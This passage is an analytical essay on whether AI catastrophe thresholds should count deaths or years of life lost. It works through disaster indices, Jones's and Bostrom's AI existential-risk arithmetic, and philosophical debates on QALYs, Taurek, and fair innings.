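- Y is the financial loss and P is income per person, so Y ÷ P is the number of years one person would need to earn the loss back. Noy keeps a quarter of that because people spend most of their time on things other than paid work.

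Noy argues in a VoxEU column that a human life should count the same everywhere, but that a dollar lost in Somalia does more harm than a dollar lost in Luxembourg. Counting losses in dollars makes disasters in rich countries look largest, but high-income countries had only 3.1% of the world's disaster losses measured in life-years from 1980 to 2012.

Noy (2015), in *Comparing the direct human impact of natural disasters*, applied the index to two disasters of 2011. New Zealand lost 180,000 life-years in the Christchurch earthquakes, and Thailand lost 2,644,000 in the floods around Bangkok. Thailand's loss was almost 15 times as large, but both countries lost about 15 days per person. According to *New measure evaluates human impact of Canterbury quake* (2015), a university press release, the New Zealand loss comes to about 150 days per person if it is divided among only the people of the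 Canterbury region.

The index can also show how California's two tests compare. At an American output of about $85,000 per person, $1 billion in damage equals 0.25 × 1,000,000,000 ÷ 85,000, or about 2,940 life-years. The formula gives the same total for 50 deaths at age 33, 38 deaths at 15 or 420 deaths at 85. So the two halves of the legal threshold happen to match fairly well when the victims are young adults who die, but not at all for injuries. Fifty people with serious injuries would add about 8 life-years, because the index uses the weight for anxiety, which is far too low for someone who has lost a leg.

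It is also hard to accept that the index would rank a cyberattack that cost $1 billion and killed nobody as seven times worse than an attack that killed 60 care home residents aged 85, a loss of 420 life-years. Doan and Noy say that no evidence could settle the one-quarter factor, but even at one twentieth, the cyberattack would rank worse. The risk modeller Robert Muir-Wood, in *The age of innocence*, objects that extra work to rebuild a city isn't the same as a shortened life, and this example is a good reason to agree.

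Doan and Noy calculate that COVID-19 caused an average loss across countries of 0.0237 life-years per person from lower output, 0.0066 from deaths and 0.0001 from illness, so output accounts for 78% of the total. Their ranking of countries by loss per person therefore puts small tourist economies such as the Maldives and Fiji near the top. They warn that some of the output loss may be double counted, since people who are dead or ill also produce less.

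Doan and Noy had no ages of the dead for disasters other than COVID-19, so their formula's death term assumes that those disasters kill at random and uses each country's median age. Muir-Wood found that people over 75 were about eight times as likely to die as the average person in the 2018 fire that destroyed Paradise, California, and in Hurricane Katrina's floods in Louisiana. For disasters like those, the formula overstates the years lost.

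UNISDR, the United Nations disaster agency, adopted the index in its *Global Assessment Report on Disaster Risk Reduction 2015* and estimated the world's losses at 42 million life-years a year. Muir-Wood writes that few others have taken it up since.

### Larger errors elsewhere

Differences in the number of years lost per death can change a total by a factor of about five, but estimates of the likelihood and size of an AI harm can be wrong by much more.

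Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, estimate the expected harm from each kind of attack by multiplying the number of attempts a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the harm per success. The ages of the dead affect only the harm per success. For cybercrime, they start from an estimate of $500 billion in damage worldwide each year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Victims reported $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024, about one-thirtieth of the central estimate. For biological attacks, they judged that there was too little evidence to support any figure.

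The chance of success is especially easy to get wrong because the analyst multiplies together the probabilities that an attacker gets through each of several stages. If the analyst overestimates each of five probabilities by 50%, the product is 7.6 times too high.

When errors like these are independent, their logarithms combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the largest error dominates. If an estimate of deaths is uncertain by a factor of ten and years lost per death by a factor of three, then total years of life lost are uncertain by a factor of about 13. Knowing the victims' ages exactly would only reduce that to ten. When time is limited, work on the probability and the death toll will therefore usually improve a risk estimate more than work on the victims' ages.

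Some errors cancel, however. If an analyst uses the same model for an attack on schools and an attack on care homes, and it overstates the chance of success tenfold for both, their ranking doesn't change. The difference in victims' ages doesn't cancel, so the unit matters most when an assessor compares similar attacks on groups whose ages are known, and least when comparing an engineered pathogen with something quite different.

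### Events that kill everyone

If an event killed everyone alive, the years of life lost per death would equal the average remaining life expectancy of the whole population. In the working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom roughly estimates this at 40 years, the rounded difference between worldwide life expectancy at birth (about 73 years) and the median age (a little over 30). That is 2.5 times the 16 years per death that Pifarré i Arolas and colleagues found for COVID-19.

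Forty years per death is probably too low, because Bostrom got it by subtraction, a shortcut that Turner and colleagues warn against. On the GBD table, a 31-year-old has about 58 years left, nearly four times the 15.3 years lost per COVID-19 death on a similarly ideal standard. The 58-year figure applies equally to a smaller event that killed people regardless of age.

Extinction ranks worst in either unit, since the victims of any smaller event would be among the dead, but the gap is wider when counted in years. The largest loss Rousson and Locatelli found for 2020 was 9.9 days per person, in Bulgaria. Extinction would take about 40 years per person, roughly 1,500 times as much.

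Deaths and years of life lost are both summed over people who die, so neither unit counts people who would never be born. An event that killed 99% of humanity would therefore score 99% as badly as one that killed everyone, although only the second would prevent all future generations.

Leaving out future people makes an enormous difference if their lives count at all. In a 2013 paper, Bostrom claimed that cutting existential risk (the risk of extinction or a comparably permanent disaster) by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives. If only the 8 billion people alive today count, a cut that small would save 80 lives on average. Bostrom's claim holds only if at least 10^16 future lives are at stake, more than a million for every person now living. The mathematician Olle Haggstrom quotes the claim in *Full speed ahead!* and says he would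 be very uneasy to see politicians take it literally.

### What living people would pay to avoid extinction

The risk of extinction can justify large spending even if future people are given no weight. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Charles Jones, 2025) starts from the value of about $10 million that American agencies place on preventing one expected death. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual US GDP per person.

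In Jones's model, people spend part of their income on safety for ten years and then face a single risk of extinction, which is 1% if they have spent nothing. He assumes spending can remove at most half of this risk, and that spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best choice is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year, which cuts the risk to 0.67%.

Jones uses years of life at one step in his calculation. He values the life of a 40-year-old with 40 years to live at $10 million. The catastrophe comes ten years later, when that person would have 30 years left, so Jones lowers the value to $7.5 million. Counting every death equally would keep the value at $10 million and make the benefit of avoiding extinction a third larger.

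The result depends on how well safety spending works, and Jones has no data on that. So he ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions, including risks from 0 to 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs, because the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it.

In a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers that Jones cites, the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. When he allowed risks up to 10%, average spending rose from 15.8% to 20.7% of GDP. Separately, he added one future generation as large as the present one to the original calculation. He counted each future life as worth two current ones, because a newborn has about twice as many years ahead as a 40-year-old. This raised average spending from 15.8% to 29.5%.

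Jones compares extinction with COVID-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in the face of a death risk of about 0.3%. He doesn't want to rely on the analogy, but accounting for the ages of the dead makes it stronger. Measured in deaths, a 1% risk of extinction is 3.3 times as bad as a 0.3% risk from COVID-19. Measured in years of life lost, it is about eight times as bad, because the average loss per person is 146 days for the extinction risk and about 18 days for COVID-19.

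### When longer lives offset the risk of death

Jones found in 2024 that fairly large risks of extinction could be worth taking if AI also lowered death rates. Bostrom later weighed the same tradeoff in years of life. He counted only people alive now and asked whether building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, would lengthen their lives on average.

Without it, he assumes, people have 40 years left. If it goes well, medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, which works out at a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. With x as the probability that it goes badly, building it raises life expectancy when:

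(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

The condition holds for any x below about 97%. Bostrom also considers a much smaller gain, from 40 years to 60, for which x must be below one third.

These limits depend heavily on how much a distant year is worth. Bostrom also models a 3% discount rate and a preference under which each extra year adds a little less value than the one before. The table shows the effect of each separately on the simple choice between building now and never building, assuming a constant yearly risk of death before and after building.

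| How years count | Highest acceptable risk, 1,400 years to gain | Highest acceptable risk, 60 years to gain |
|---|---|---|
| Every year equally | 97% | 33% |
| Each extra year worth slightly less | 93% | 26% |
| Discounted at 3% a year | 44% | 15% |

All six limits are far above the 1% risk that Jones would spend 15.8% of GDP to reduce. The two results are compatible because Jones asked how much to spend on making AI safer once people have decided to build it.

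The choice is rarely between building AI now and never building it, so most of Bostrom's paper is about when to build. Waiting gives researchers time to make the system safer, but people keep dying in the meantime. In most of his cases the best delay is between zero and a few years, often as a short pause once the system exists and researchers can test it. He accepts that the best date could be much later if other medical advances were about to extend lives.

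Bostrom's assumption of a constant risk of death makes waiting look worse than it is. With a life expectancy of 40 years, it implies that 2.5% of people die each year, but his own figure of 170,000 deaths a day is about 0.8% of the world's population a year. Over a delay of a few years, his model therefore overstates deaths about threefold.

Haggstrom objects to the whole approach. Most people, he argues, wouldn't accept even a 1% chance of being killed in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000, so a calculation in life-years doesn't describe what they want. He cites no survey, though the claim is easy to believe. He also thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone takes such a risk, and complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. Finally, he cares about future generations, whom Bostrom leaves out.

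Bostrom acknowledges that omission. He writes that his analysis doesn't by itself imply any policy, and in a post introducing *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* he advises readers not to fixate on the numbers. Haggstrom calls this a way to deny responsibility for the conclusions. Haggstrom's objections are stronger against using the paper to guide policy than against its arithmetic, which follows from its assumptions.

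A weakness of this arithmetic is that a sum of years ignores who receives them. Killing 96% of people for certain and giving the other 4% lives of 1,400 years would produce an average of 56 years, more than the present 40, but hardly anyone would call that an improvement. Bostrom's gamble differs in that everyone faces the same risk and shares the same hope, but the expected total of life-years is the same in both cases.

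The gamble is also better for people with fewer years left. If success added 20 years to every life, a person with 10 years left would gain on average at any risk below 67%, while a person with 60 years left would gain only if the risk were below 25%. Bostrom likewise concludes that the old and the sick have reason to want superintelligence sooner than the young and healthy do.

None of this would matter under California's law, because its definition of catastrophic risk counts only harm, so any years of life AI might add can't reduce the total. But an assessor weighing benefits against risk under the FRONTIER Act could measure both in years of life. The assessor would then be comparing speculative gains in lifespan with a real chance of mass death, and on Bostrom's assumptions the gains would usually outweigh the risk.

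## The moral arguments for equal deaths and for years

The care home attack causes more deaths, but the school attack causes more years of life lost (YLL), so deciding which is worse takes a moral judgment. Philosophers and economists have argued for decades about whether to count lives or years, mostly in discussing which patients a hospital should save when it can't save them all. Some of their arguments are weaker, and others stronger, when applied to killing people rather than treating them.

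### Every death counts the same

Much of the case for counting people comes from the British philosopher John Harris. Everyone who wants to go on living, Harris (1985), in *The Value of Life*, pointed out, has something they value equally, which is the rest of their life. Hardly anyone knows how long that will be. To a dying person, a few months can be as precious as decades are to a student, because they are all the time that person has. His argument runs roughly like this:

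1. A life matters chiefly to the person whose life it is.
2. Anyone who wants to go on living loses everything by dying, whether they had six months left or sixty years.
3. People who want equally strongly to live therefore suffer the same injustice when someone cuts their lives short.
4. So each death counts for one, and an event that kills more people is worse.

Harris imagines a fire in a lecture theatre, where rescuers can reach only some of the students. He thinks it would be offensive for the rescuers to shout "youngest first", even if the students ranged in age from 17 to 55.

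Harris used the same idea against quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) in *QALYfying the value of life* (1987). In his example, seven patients will die without treatment. Six would gain one year each, and the seventh, George, would gain seven years from an operation that costs five times as much as each of the other treatments. Treating George gains seven years for five units of money, while treating the others gains six years for six units, so George has priority on cost per QALY. Harris objects that this gives no value to the lives of the other six. Each patient might prefer seven years to one for themselves, but that doesn't commit the other six to letting George have seven years while they die.

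Harris wrote, "Each life counts for one and that is why more count for more." He applied this to disasters too, and thought a disaster was greater the more victims it had.

The claim that everyone loses everything is the doubtful step, because some people have more to lose than others. *Against "Saving Lives"* (Chappell 2015) describes a hospital with a small stock of a rare drug. The hospital can save either Alice, who would live another 20 years, or both Brian and Cody, who have cancer and would live another five years each. Harris's rule favours Brian and Cody. Chappell would save Alice, because she would lose more by dying than the two men would together.

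Chappell thinks Harris confuses the worth of a person with the size of a benefit to that person. Harris himself had approvingly quoted an example from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin that shows the difference. A parent has one dose of a drug and two children, one dying of a disease and the other merely uncomfortable from it. Equal concern for the children means giving the dose to the one with more to lose, not tossing a coin for it.

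The blog post *Are QALYs Discriminatory?* (2009) applies Harris's rule to an extreme case, where the rule would have a doctor give two 90-year-olds one more month each instead of giving a teenager many decades. Harris has a partial reply, since he accepted that a few extra hours or days may not be worth having and thought the patient should judge that. But many 90-year-olds would want the month.

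Harris also describes a case that is a problem for his own view. One drug would give 120,000 cancer patients an extra month each, and another would give 1,000 patients an extra ten years each. The first drug helps 120 times as many people, yet he expects readers to prefer the second. Counting life-years doesn't support that preference either, because both drugs add 10,000 years, and the first would add more if it helped 121,000 people.

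The same thing happens with harms. A heatwave that brought 120,000 deaths forward by a month would have the same YLL as a disease that took ten years from each of 1,000 people, but the disease seems worse. Chappell can partly explain this, because he allows that some years matter more to a person's wellbeing than others, whereas a plain sum of years counts them all equally.

Harris is right that nobody's interests should count for less because of who they are. But people of equal worth can lose different amounts by dying, so equal worth doesn't by itself support counting deaths instead of years of life lost.

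### Taurek's objection to adding people up

Both units assume that losses to different people add up to a larger loss. The philosopher John Taurek denied this in *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977). In his example, six people need a drug to survive. One of them, David, needs the whole supply, and the other five need a fifth of it each. Most people think the owner of the drug should save the five.

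Taurek begins with a case in which David owns the drug. David may surely keep it, and the five strangers would be murderers if they took it by force. If David may put his own life first, Taurek argues, then a friend who owns the drug may put David's life first too. And if merely liking David is enough to excuse the friend, there can't have been a strong duty to save the five.

That leaves the claim that five deaths are simply worse than one. Taurek asks for whom they are worse. Each of the five would lose a life, and so would David, but nobody would lose five lives. In the same way, he says, many people's minor headaches don't add up to anyone having a migraine. He thinks an owner with no ties to any of the six should toss a coin to give everyone a 50% chance, and he would do the same with fifty people on one side and one on the other.

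If he is right, a legal threshold of more than 50 deaths rests on a mistake, because the 51st death makes nothing worse for the other 50 victims. A threshold in years of life lost fails for the same reason. No pupil in the school attack loses the total of 2,800 years, since each loses about 70.

Years per death may be easier to defend on Taurek's view than total deaths or total years, because he compares losses one person at a time. He would spare the person with more to lose if the gap between two people's losses were large enough. The gap between a pupil's 70 years and a resident's five might be large enough. But he doesn't discuss age, and his standard is demanding, because he denies any general duty to save one stranger's life rather than another stranger's arm.

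The philosopher Derek Parfit replied to that last claim in *Innumerate Ethics* (1978), asking whether a bystander differs from the person whose arm is at stake. A plausible difference is that the arm belongs to that person. People may give special weight to their own bodies, but it doesn't follow that a stranger may do so for them.

Others accept part of Taurek's view. Sanders (1988), in *Why the numbers should sometimes count*, separates losses to people, which don't add up, from losses of people, which Taurek refuses to consider because that would treat people like objects. Sanders argues that the numbers are still always relevant, and sometimes decisive. *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities* defends tossing a coin to decide whether to save 1,000,000 people or 1,000,001 others, but only because the fairness of the toss can outweigh one extra life.

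Another reply to Taurek starts with a rescuer who can save only one of two people, where a coin toss seems fair. If a third person joins one side and the rescuer still tosses a coin, the added person seems to have made no difference. Taurek can answer that the added person did count, because the coin gave them the same chance as everyone else.

For laws, the best answer to Taurek is that people can agree on a rule before they know whom it will help. Someone equally likely to be any of the six has a five in six chance of living if the rule is to save the larger group and a one in two chance if it is to toss a coin, so everyone's prospects are better under the first rule. Taurek's argument also sets aside special obligations, such as an army doctor's duty to soldiers, and a government has such obligations to all its citizens. His objection is therefore much weaker against a law than against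 a private rescuer. Most people's intuitions also go against him, since the overwhelming majority of those surveyed in *The Intensive Care Lifeboat* sent the lifeboat to the larger group.

### More years, a greater loss

The argument for years starts from what makes death bad:

1. Death harms people by taking away the good life they would otherwise have had.
2. Other things being equal, the more years of good life it takes, the greater the harm.
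3. Harms to different people add up.
4. So an event that takes more years of life is worse.

Philosophers call the opening premise the deprivation account, and Chappell takes it from a 1970 essay by Thomas Nagel. On this account, death can be bad for someone who feels nothing afterwards because the harm is the difference between the life they had and the longer one they would have had.

Harris and his opponents disagree about whether equality applies to people, as Harris holds, or to years of life. In a reply printed with Harris's article, Alan Williams, an economist who helped to develop QALYs, argued for years, writing that a given improvement in health should have the same value whoever receives it.

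The deprivation account also creates a difficulty for standard YLL, because it makes the loss from a death depend on how long that particular person would have lived. It therefore supports using estimates adjusted for illness, such as Ferenci's for Hungary.

The philosopher and economist John Broome developed a theory of how to add such losses together. In *Qalys* (1993), he tried to give QALYs a sound theoretical basis, but he objected to one common way of adjusting for quality and left one serious difficulty unsolved. His book *Weighing Lives* (2004) addresses the wider question of how to compare outcomes that differ in how many people live and for how long. It treats the badness of a death as the difference between a shorter and a longer life, and weighs gains and losses across people.

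Broome's question is wider because many choices also affect who will be born. Harris thought this was a problem for anyone who values life-years. He argued that if the total number of years lived is what matters, the best policy is to increase the population, and birth control looks like a harm. The obvious reply is to count only people who already exist, on the view that adding a person is neither good nor bad in itself. Broome argues that this view is intuitive but incoherent.

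Counting years of life lost avoids the problem by leaving out people who are never born, but a full theory of the value of life-years would have to account for them.

### The death of a newborn

If a death is worse the more years of life it takes, a newborn's death is the worst. On the GBD life table, ten newborns' deaths would count for about as much as the deaths of 14 people aged 25. Many people would consider the death of a 25-year-old worse than a newborn's, because the 25-year-old had plans, relationships and some idea of the future they were losing.

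In *The Ethics of Killing* (2002), the philosopher Jeff McMahan offers a way to keep the deprivation account without this result. He argues that the size of the loss also depends on how psychologically connected the victim is to their own future. Memories, intentions and a continuing character tie a 25-year-old to the person they would have been at 40. A newborn has almost none of these ties, so the future they lose belongs to them in a much weaker sense. McMahan calls what a person has at stake at a given moment their time-relative interest.

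Suppose, for illustration, that a newborn has a tenth of the full interest in its future, a five-year-old six tenths, and a 25-year-old all of it. Their deaths would then count for about 9, 50 and 64 years instead of 89, 84 and 64, and the 25-year-old's death would be the worst.

McMahan's discount is hard to put into a statistic because nobody has a scale for psychological ties, and any set of fractions would be as open to dispute as the age weights in the first GBD study. The discount also seems to apply to people with advanced dementia, whose ties to their own future are weak too. Many care home residents have dementia, so the discount would make the care home attack look even smaller.

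Chappell takes no position on McMahan's view. He argues that someone who doubts that a newborn's death is the worst can still hold that greater losses matter more, and should instead reject the assumption that newborns lose the most.

### Disability and double jeopardy

Using QALYs to measure losses makes the death of a disabled person count for less. Harris called the equivalent problem in health care double jeopardy. In his example, an accident leaves someone with a poor quality of life, and using QALYs then gives her low priority for life-saving treatment because of it.

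The philosopher Peter Singer and three co-authors tried to identify what was sound in the charge and to show that QALYs could still be defended, in *Double jeopardy and the use of QALYs in health care allocation* (Singer, McKie and colleagues, 1995). *QALYs and the original position*, a set of Pomona College class notes on the exchange, describes two parts to their reply.

Singer and colleagues argue that using QALYs often helps people in poor health, because a treatment that improves quality of life can do more for them than for people who are already well. They concede that disabled people, and people with fewer years ahead, can lose out when the treatment is life-saving. For these cases, they ask what self-interested people would choose from behind John Rawls's veil of ignorance, where people pick the rules without knowing who they will turn out to be. They argue that such people would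 want to save whoever has most to gain from being alive.

A lecturer at Pomona works out the arithmetic for a case in which Otto and Richard both need the same heart, which would give Otto 20 more years and Richard 38. Someone with an equal chance of being either man can expect to gain 0.5 × 38 = 19 years if the heart always goes to Richard, and 0.25 × 20 + 0.25 × 38 = 14.5 years if the two men draw lots.

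Harris replied that everyone has an equal interest in continuing to live, so people behind the veil have no reason to prefer Richard. He also distrusted the method, since people behind a veil might choose something unjust, such as slavery. Rawls thought they would choose the rule with the best worst outcome, but that doesn't settle this case because the worst outcome is death under both rules. Singer's side answered that being eligible for a lottery is no advantage if the chance of getting the heart is still 50%.

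The same test applies to the two attacks. Suppose a government can prevent only one of them, and someone behind the veil of ignorance is equally likely to be any of the 100 potential victims.

| Attack prevented | Chance of surviving | Expected extra years |
|---|---|---|
| Care home, 60 residents with 5 years each | 60% | 3 |
| School, 40 pupils with 70 years each | 40% | 28 |

Someone who wants the best chance of survival would protect the care home, and someone who wants the most life would protect the school. Most people choosing for themselves would surely take the 28 years. Harris answers that a choice people would make for themselves doesn't settle who should live when the choice is between different people. The veil of ignorance is more convincing than his answer allows, at least for laws, because each person behind it accepts a rule for everybody rather than giving up a life they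 already know is theirs.

Singer and colleagues' defence works less well when the unit measures harm instead of treatment. In a hospital, a disabled patient may lose priority for a heart transplant but gain it for an operation that restores mobility. An attack offers no such compensation because it only takes health away. Victims who were already disabled or ill have less health to lose on the QALY scale, so the harm done to them adds less to the adjusted total.

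Negative weights make this worse. Schneider (2021), in *The QALY is ableist*, notes that the QALY scale ranks some health states below death, so extending the lives of people in them counts as a loss. The weights come from the general public, although patients in those states usually consider their lives well worth living. On this scale, an attack that killed these patients would count as reducing total harm.

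Ignoring quality of life avoids that result, but it causes a different problem in health care. Beckstead and Ord, in *Bubbles under the wallpaper*, imagine two 20-year-olds, Alice and Beth, who will die without treatment. The clinic can treat only one of them. Alice would survive but go blind. Beth has two possible treatments, and strongly prefers the one that gives her fewer years but preserves her sight. The table uses a weight of 0.5 for a year of blindness, which they say is common.

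| Treatment | Result | Years | QALYs |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Alice lives 45 years, blind | 45 | 22.5 |
| Y | Beth lives 60 years, blind | 60 | 30 |
| Z | Beth lives 35 years in full health | 35 | 35 |

Counting only years ranks Y above Z, which goes against Beth's own wishes and benefits nobody. Counting QALYs ranks Z above X, so Alice dies because she would have been blind, even though she would have lived longer. Choosing X over Y would mean choosing a smaller benefit over a larger one for no reason. Anyone who avoids all three results must prefer Y to X, Z to Y and X to Z, which is circular. Beckstead and Ord show that lotteries don't escape the problem, and conclude that the disability objection is not a clear reason to abandon QALYs.

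Their dilemma depends on trading length of life against quality. A measure that covers only deaths doesn't require that trade, so it can count a disabled person's lost years in full without disadvantaging anyone. Standard YLL already do this. A threshold that also includes injuries does require the trade, because somebody must decide how many years of blindness are as bad as a death.

### Poverty and the choice of life table

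Using national life tables has a similar effect on poor people, because a baby's death in Nagano then counts for more than a baby's death in the Central African Republic.

A standard life table removes this difference. The current GBD table also gives men and women the same life expectancy, unlike the older standard. Harris had warned that life-year measures could favour one sex or race over another.

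A standard table departs from the deprivation account. If the loss is the life a person would really have had, someone with a life expectancy of 55 doesn't lose 88 years by dying at birth. One defence of the table is that the short life expectancy is itself an injustice, so a measure of harm shouldn't count the death for less because of it. That is a good reason, but it rests on fairness rather than on the deprivation account, the original reason for counting years. Anyone who accepts it agrees that YLL should sometimes record more years than the victim was likely to have.

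With a standard table, the bias may run the other way. Each COVID-19 death in Moldova counted for nearly twice as many years as one in Belgium, because the victims were younger. Harris objected to a related result, that counting life-years seems to give societies with a lower average age a stronger claim to foreign aid. He imagined a country left with an old population because many of its young people had died in a war. Under a life-year calculation, that country might not be worth helping.

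### Wrongs and losses

Harris's strongest language is about discrimination. He thinks a health service that refuses an old person treatment in favour of a younger one treats the old person's life as worth less. Counting the dead after an attack does not deny anyone treatment, so part of his objection does not apply there.

Another part of the case for counting deaths equally grows stronger when the deaths are killings. Murdering a 90-year-old is no less wrong than murdering a 20-year-old, and it would be no defence that the victim had only a few years left. McMahan's account of loss makes deaths very unequal, but he also holds that killing one person is as wrong as killing another, however much each had to lose, because the wrong lies in failing to respect the person.

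If ransomware kills a hospital patient who would otherwise have died in two weeks, the attacker has killed someone and the victim has lost two weeks of life. Whether the attacker killed someone and how much life the victim lost are separate judgments.

The argument for using deaths in a catastrophe threshold is that the number of victims is also the number of people wronged. An attacker who kills 60 care home residents had no right to kill any of them. California's definition already depends partly on wrongdoing, since one of its conditions is conduct that would be murder or assault if a person did it. A threshold also decides when the law protects people. The deaths of ten pupils would be enough to meet a threshold of 700 years of life lost, but it would take the deaths of 140 care home residents. The residents could fairly complain that the law gave them less protection. Harris made the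 same complaint about criminal justice, where applying QALYs might mean jury trials only for defendants with enough life ahead of them to benefit.

The argument for years is that a threshold of 50 deaths doesn't measure wrongs either. Killing one person is as wrong as killing any one of 50, but lawmakers set the line at more than 50 because they care about scale. Scale needs a unit, and years of life lost fit the deprivation account of why death is bad. Many of the harms also involve no murderer. A developer who fails to prevent a blackout or a laboratory accident may be at fault, but the degree of fault depends on what the developer could have foreseen, not on the victims' ages. And a company with too few engineers to fix every danger faces much the same choice as Chappell's hospital. If it counts only deaths, it gives a child's whole future the same weight as a dying patient's last two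 weeks, which Chappell would call an injustice to the child.

The residents' complaint is strong if the threshold decides whom the law protects. It is weaker if the law protects everyone in the same way and uses years only to decide which large disaster to prepare for first.

Each unit also handles a pair of cases badly. An attack that kills 50 pupils and one that kills 50 care home residents are equal by death count, though even someone who thinks both attackers equally wicked would probably say that more was lost at the school. If one attack kills ten pupils and another kills 140 residents, the two are equal in years of life lost, but it is hard to believe that the 130 extra killings add nothing.

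## The fair innings arguments

Fair innings arguments are based on how long each person had already lived, which neither a death count nor years of life lost (YLL) records. The name comes from cricket, where an innings is a turn at batting. Supporters hold that everyone should have the chance to reach a certain age, and that people who haven't reached it have a stronger claim than people who have.

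Early in the pandemic, a post on an LSE blog gave the fair innings argument separately from the loss of future years. An 80-year-old who dies of COVID-19 loses about 9 years and a 40-year-old about 42. The 80-year-old has also already had a long life, unlike the 40-year-old. The two reasons usually lead to the same conclusion, because people who have lived many years have few left. They lead to different conclusions when a young person is already dying, or when an old person is in very good health.

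### Harris and the span of 70 years

Harris's 1985 chapter, which argued for valuing every life equally, also discussed fair innings as a possible exception. He set the span at 70 years, the biblical three score and ten. On this argument, someone who dies before 70 has missed out on a reasonable share of life, but someone who reaches 70 has had that share. A hospital may then withhold treatment that would extend their life if it needs the resources to help someone else reach 70. Below 70 his usual rule holds, so a 25-year-old and a 60-year-old who need the same bed should toss a coin for it.

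Maximising years gives a different answer. On the GBD table a 60-year-old has about 30 years left and a 25-year-old has 64, so plain YLL counts the younger person's death about twice as heavily. The two approaches can rank deaths in opposite orders. Suppose an attack kills a 30-year-old with cancer who had a year to live and a healthy 76-year-old who had about 17. In YLL adjusted for illness, the older person's death is about 17 times as bad. On Harris's argument the 30-year-old suffers the greater injustice, because she never had her fair innings. According to Tsuchiya (2000), in *QALYs and ageism*, McKie and colleagues concluded for this sort of reason that fair innings can't justify maximising QALYs.

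Harris's argument differs from the fixed cut-off method of counting years, though the two are easily confused. Donald Gould, a doctor whom Harris quotes, counted the years of life that Danes lost annually by dying between the ages of 1 and 70. Only 20,000 of Denmark's 50,000 annual deaths fell in that range. They accounted for 264,000 lost years, including 80,000 from accidents and suicides and 40,000 from coronary heart disease. Gould's method counts a death at 25 as a loss of 45 years and a death at 60 as a loss of 10, whereas Harris counts the two alike. Harris also noted that five more years of life for a 70-year-old are still five years gained. One extra year each for 265,000 Danes in their seventies would add up to more than Gould's total of lost years.

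Harris raised the main difficulty with his own rule. A 30-year-old competing with a 40-year-old can say that, to her, 40 looks like a pretty fair innings, and a 20-year-old can say the same about 30. If the argument works each time, the threshold falls towards zero and the rule becomes "always save the younger person".

One reply compares life to running a mile. If most people need seven minutes, a runner who gets four minutes has had no fairer a chance than one who gets three, since neither can finish. Harris thought this only half right, because people value the distance they cover as well as finishing. He settled for a vague cutoff, under which doctors should prefer the younger patient only when no reasonable person would doubt that one patient is nearing old age and the other isn't. He thought it might be acceptable to choose a 30-year-old over a 65-year-old, so on his looser version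 a 65-year-old may already count as nearing old age.

The philosopher Michael Lockwood accepted the slide and defended giving priority to the younger patient at any age. Harris objected that this has an absurd implication. If the aim is to stop one person getting more life than another, doctors should save the younger patient only on condition that somebody kills her when she reaches the older patient's present age. Davies (2015), in *Fair Innings and Time-Relative Claims*, attributes a milder position to the philosopher Greg Bognar, in which each year a person has lived slightly weakens their claim to more. This position needs no cut-off age and doesn't aim at equal lifespans, so it avoids Harris's objection.

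Harris called fair innings a "counsel of despair", to be used only when not everyone can be saved. He later abandoned it. According to Holm (2024), in *The Contested Value of Life*, Harris's mature view is that age should not matter at all among people who want to go on living.

### Williams's weights

Alan Williams (1997), in *Intergenerational Equity*, quantified the idea. He thought age at death was only a first approximation of a person's innings, because seventy years of bad health is a smaller share than seventy years of good health. He therefore measured innings in lifetime QALYs. Nord (2005), in *Concerns for the worse off*, notes that this goes further than the original argument, which was about claims on length of life.

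Williams imagined a community that would accept somewhat less health in total if its members' lifetime amounts were more equal. How much it would give up determines the fair innings, F, and the weight on each year of health that a person gains. For someone whose lifetime total is H QALYs, the weight is:

Weight = (F ÷ H)^(1 + r)

Here r measures the community's dislike of inequality. At r = −1 every weight is 1, and the rule just maximises QALYs. As r rises, people with poor lifetime totals get more priority. Nobody has established a value for r. In Oliver (2009), *An explorative study of "preferred" health care decision rules*, the weights are F ÷ H, which is equivalent to r = 0.

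Williams estimated F at 61 QALYs for British men. Men in the two highest social classes could expect a lifetime total of 65.8 QALYs at birth, 66.0 at age 20, 66.5 at 40, 67.6 at 60 and 73.9 at 80. Because the total rises with age, their weights fall, but only from 0.93 at birth to 0.83 at 80.

These weights describe people with a normal future ahead of them, which victims of a disaster don't have. Tsuchiya points out that a young patient gets a weight above 1 only because she will otherwise die short of the fair innings. For her, H is the health she has already had. A 5-year-old has had about 5 QALYs, so the first extra year counts for roughly 61 ÷ 5 = 12.2, and the weight shrinks with every year she adds. Adding up the shrinking weights for a person of age a with L years left, with r at zero and every year in full health, gives:

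Weighted loss = F × ln((a + L) ÷ a)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. With the GBD life expectancies, a death at 5 comes to 176, a death at 25 to 78 and a death at 85 to 7. F multiplies every value equally, so raising it from 61 to 70 would not change how any two deaths compare.

### The complete lives system

In 2009 the bioethicists Govind Persad, Alan Wertheimer and Ezekiel Emanuel proposed the complete lives system. They compared eight ways of sharing out scarce treatment, listed in *How to Fairly Allocate Scarce Medical Resources*, and rejected two. They argued that waiting lists favour well-off people and invite corruption, and that treating the sickest first ignores how much the treatment will help and neglects people who may be even worse off later.

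Persad and colleagues' system gives priority to people who have not yet lived a complete life, and also considers prognosis and the number of lives saved. *Pediatric cardiac care for the economically disadvantaged in India* notes that the system ranks infants ahead of old people, children ahead of newborns, and adolescents and young adults highest. Persad and colleagues reasoned that an early death would waste the years of education and parental care adolescents have already received, while infants have received little so far.

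The result resembles the age weights in the first GBD study, but the reasons differ. Tsuchiya classifies those weights as based on efficiency, not fairness.

### Five deaths under each rule

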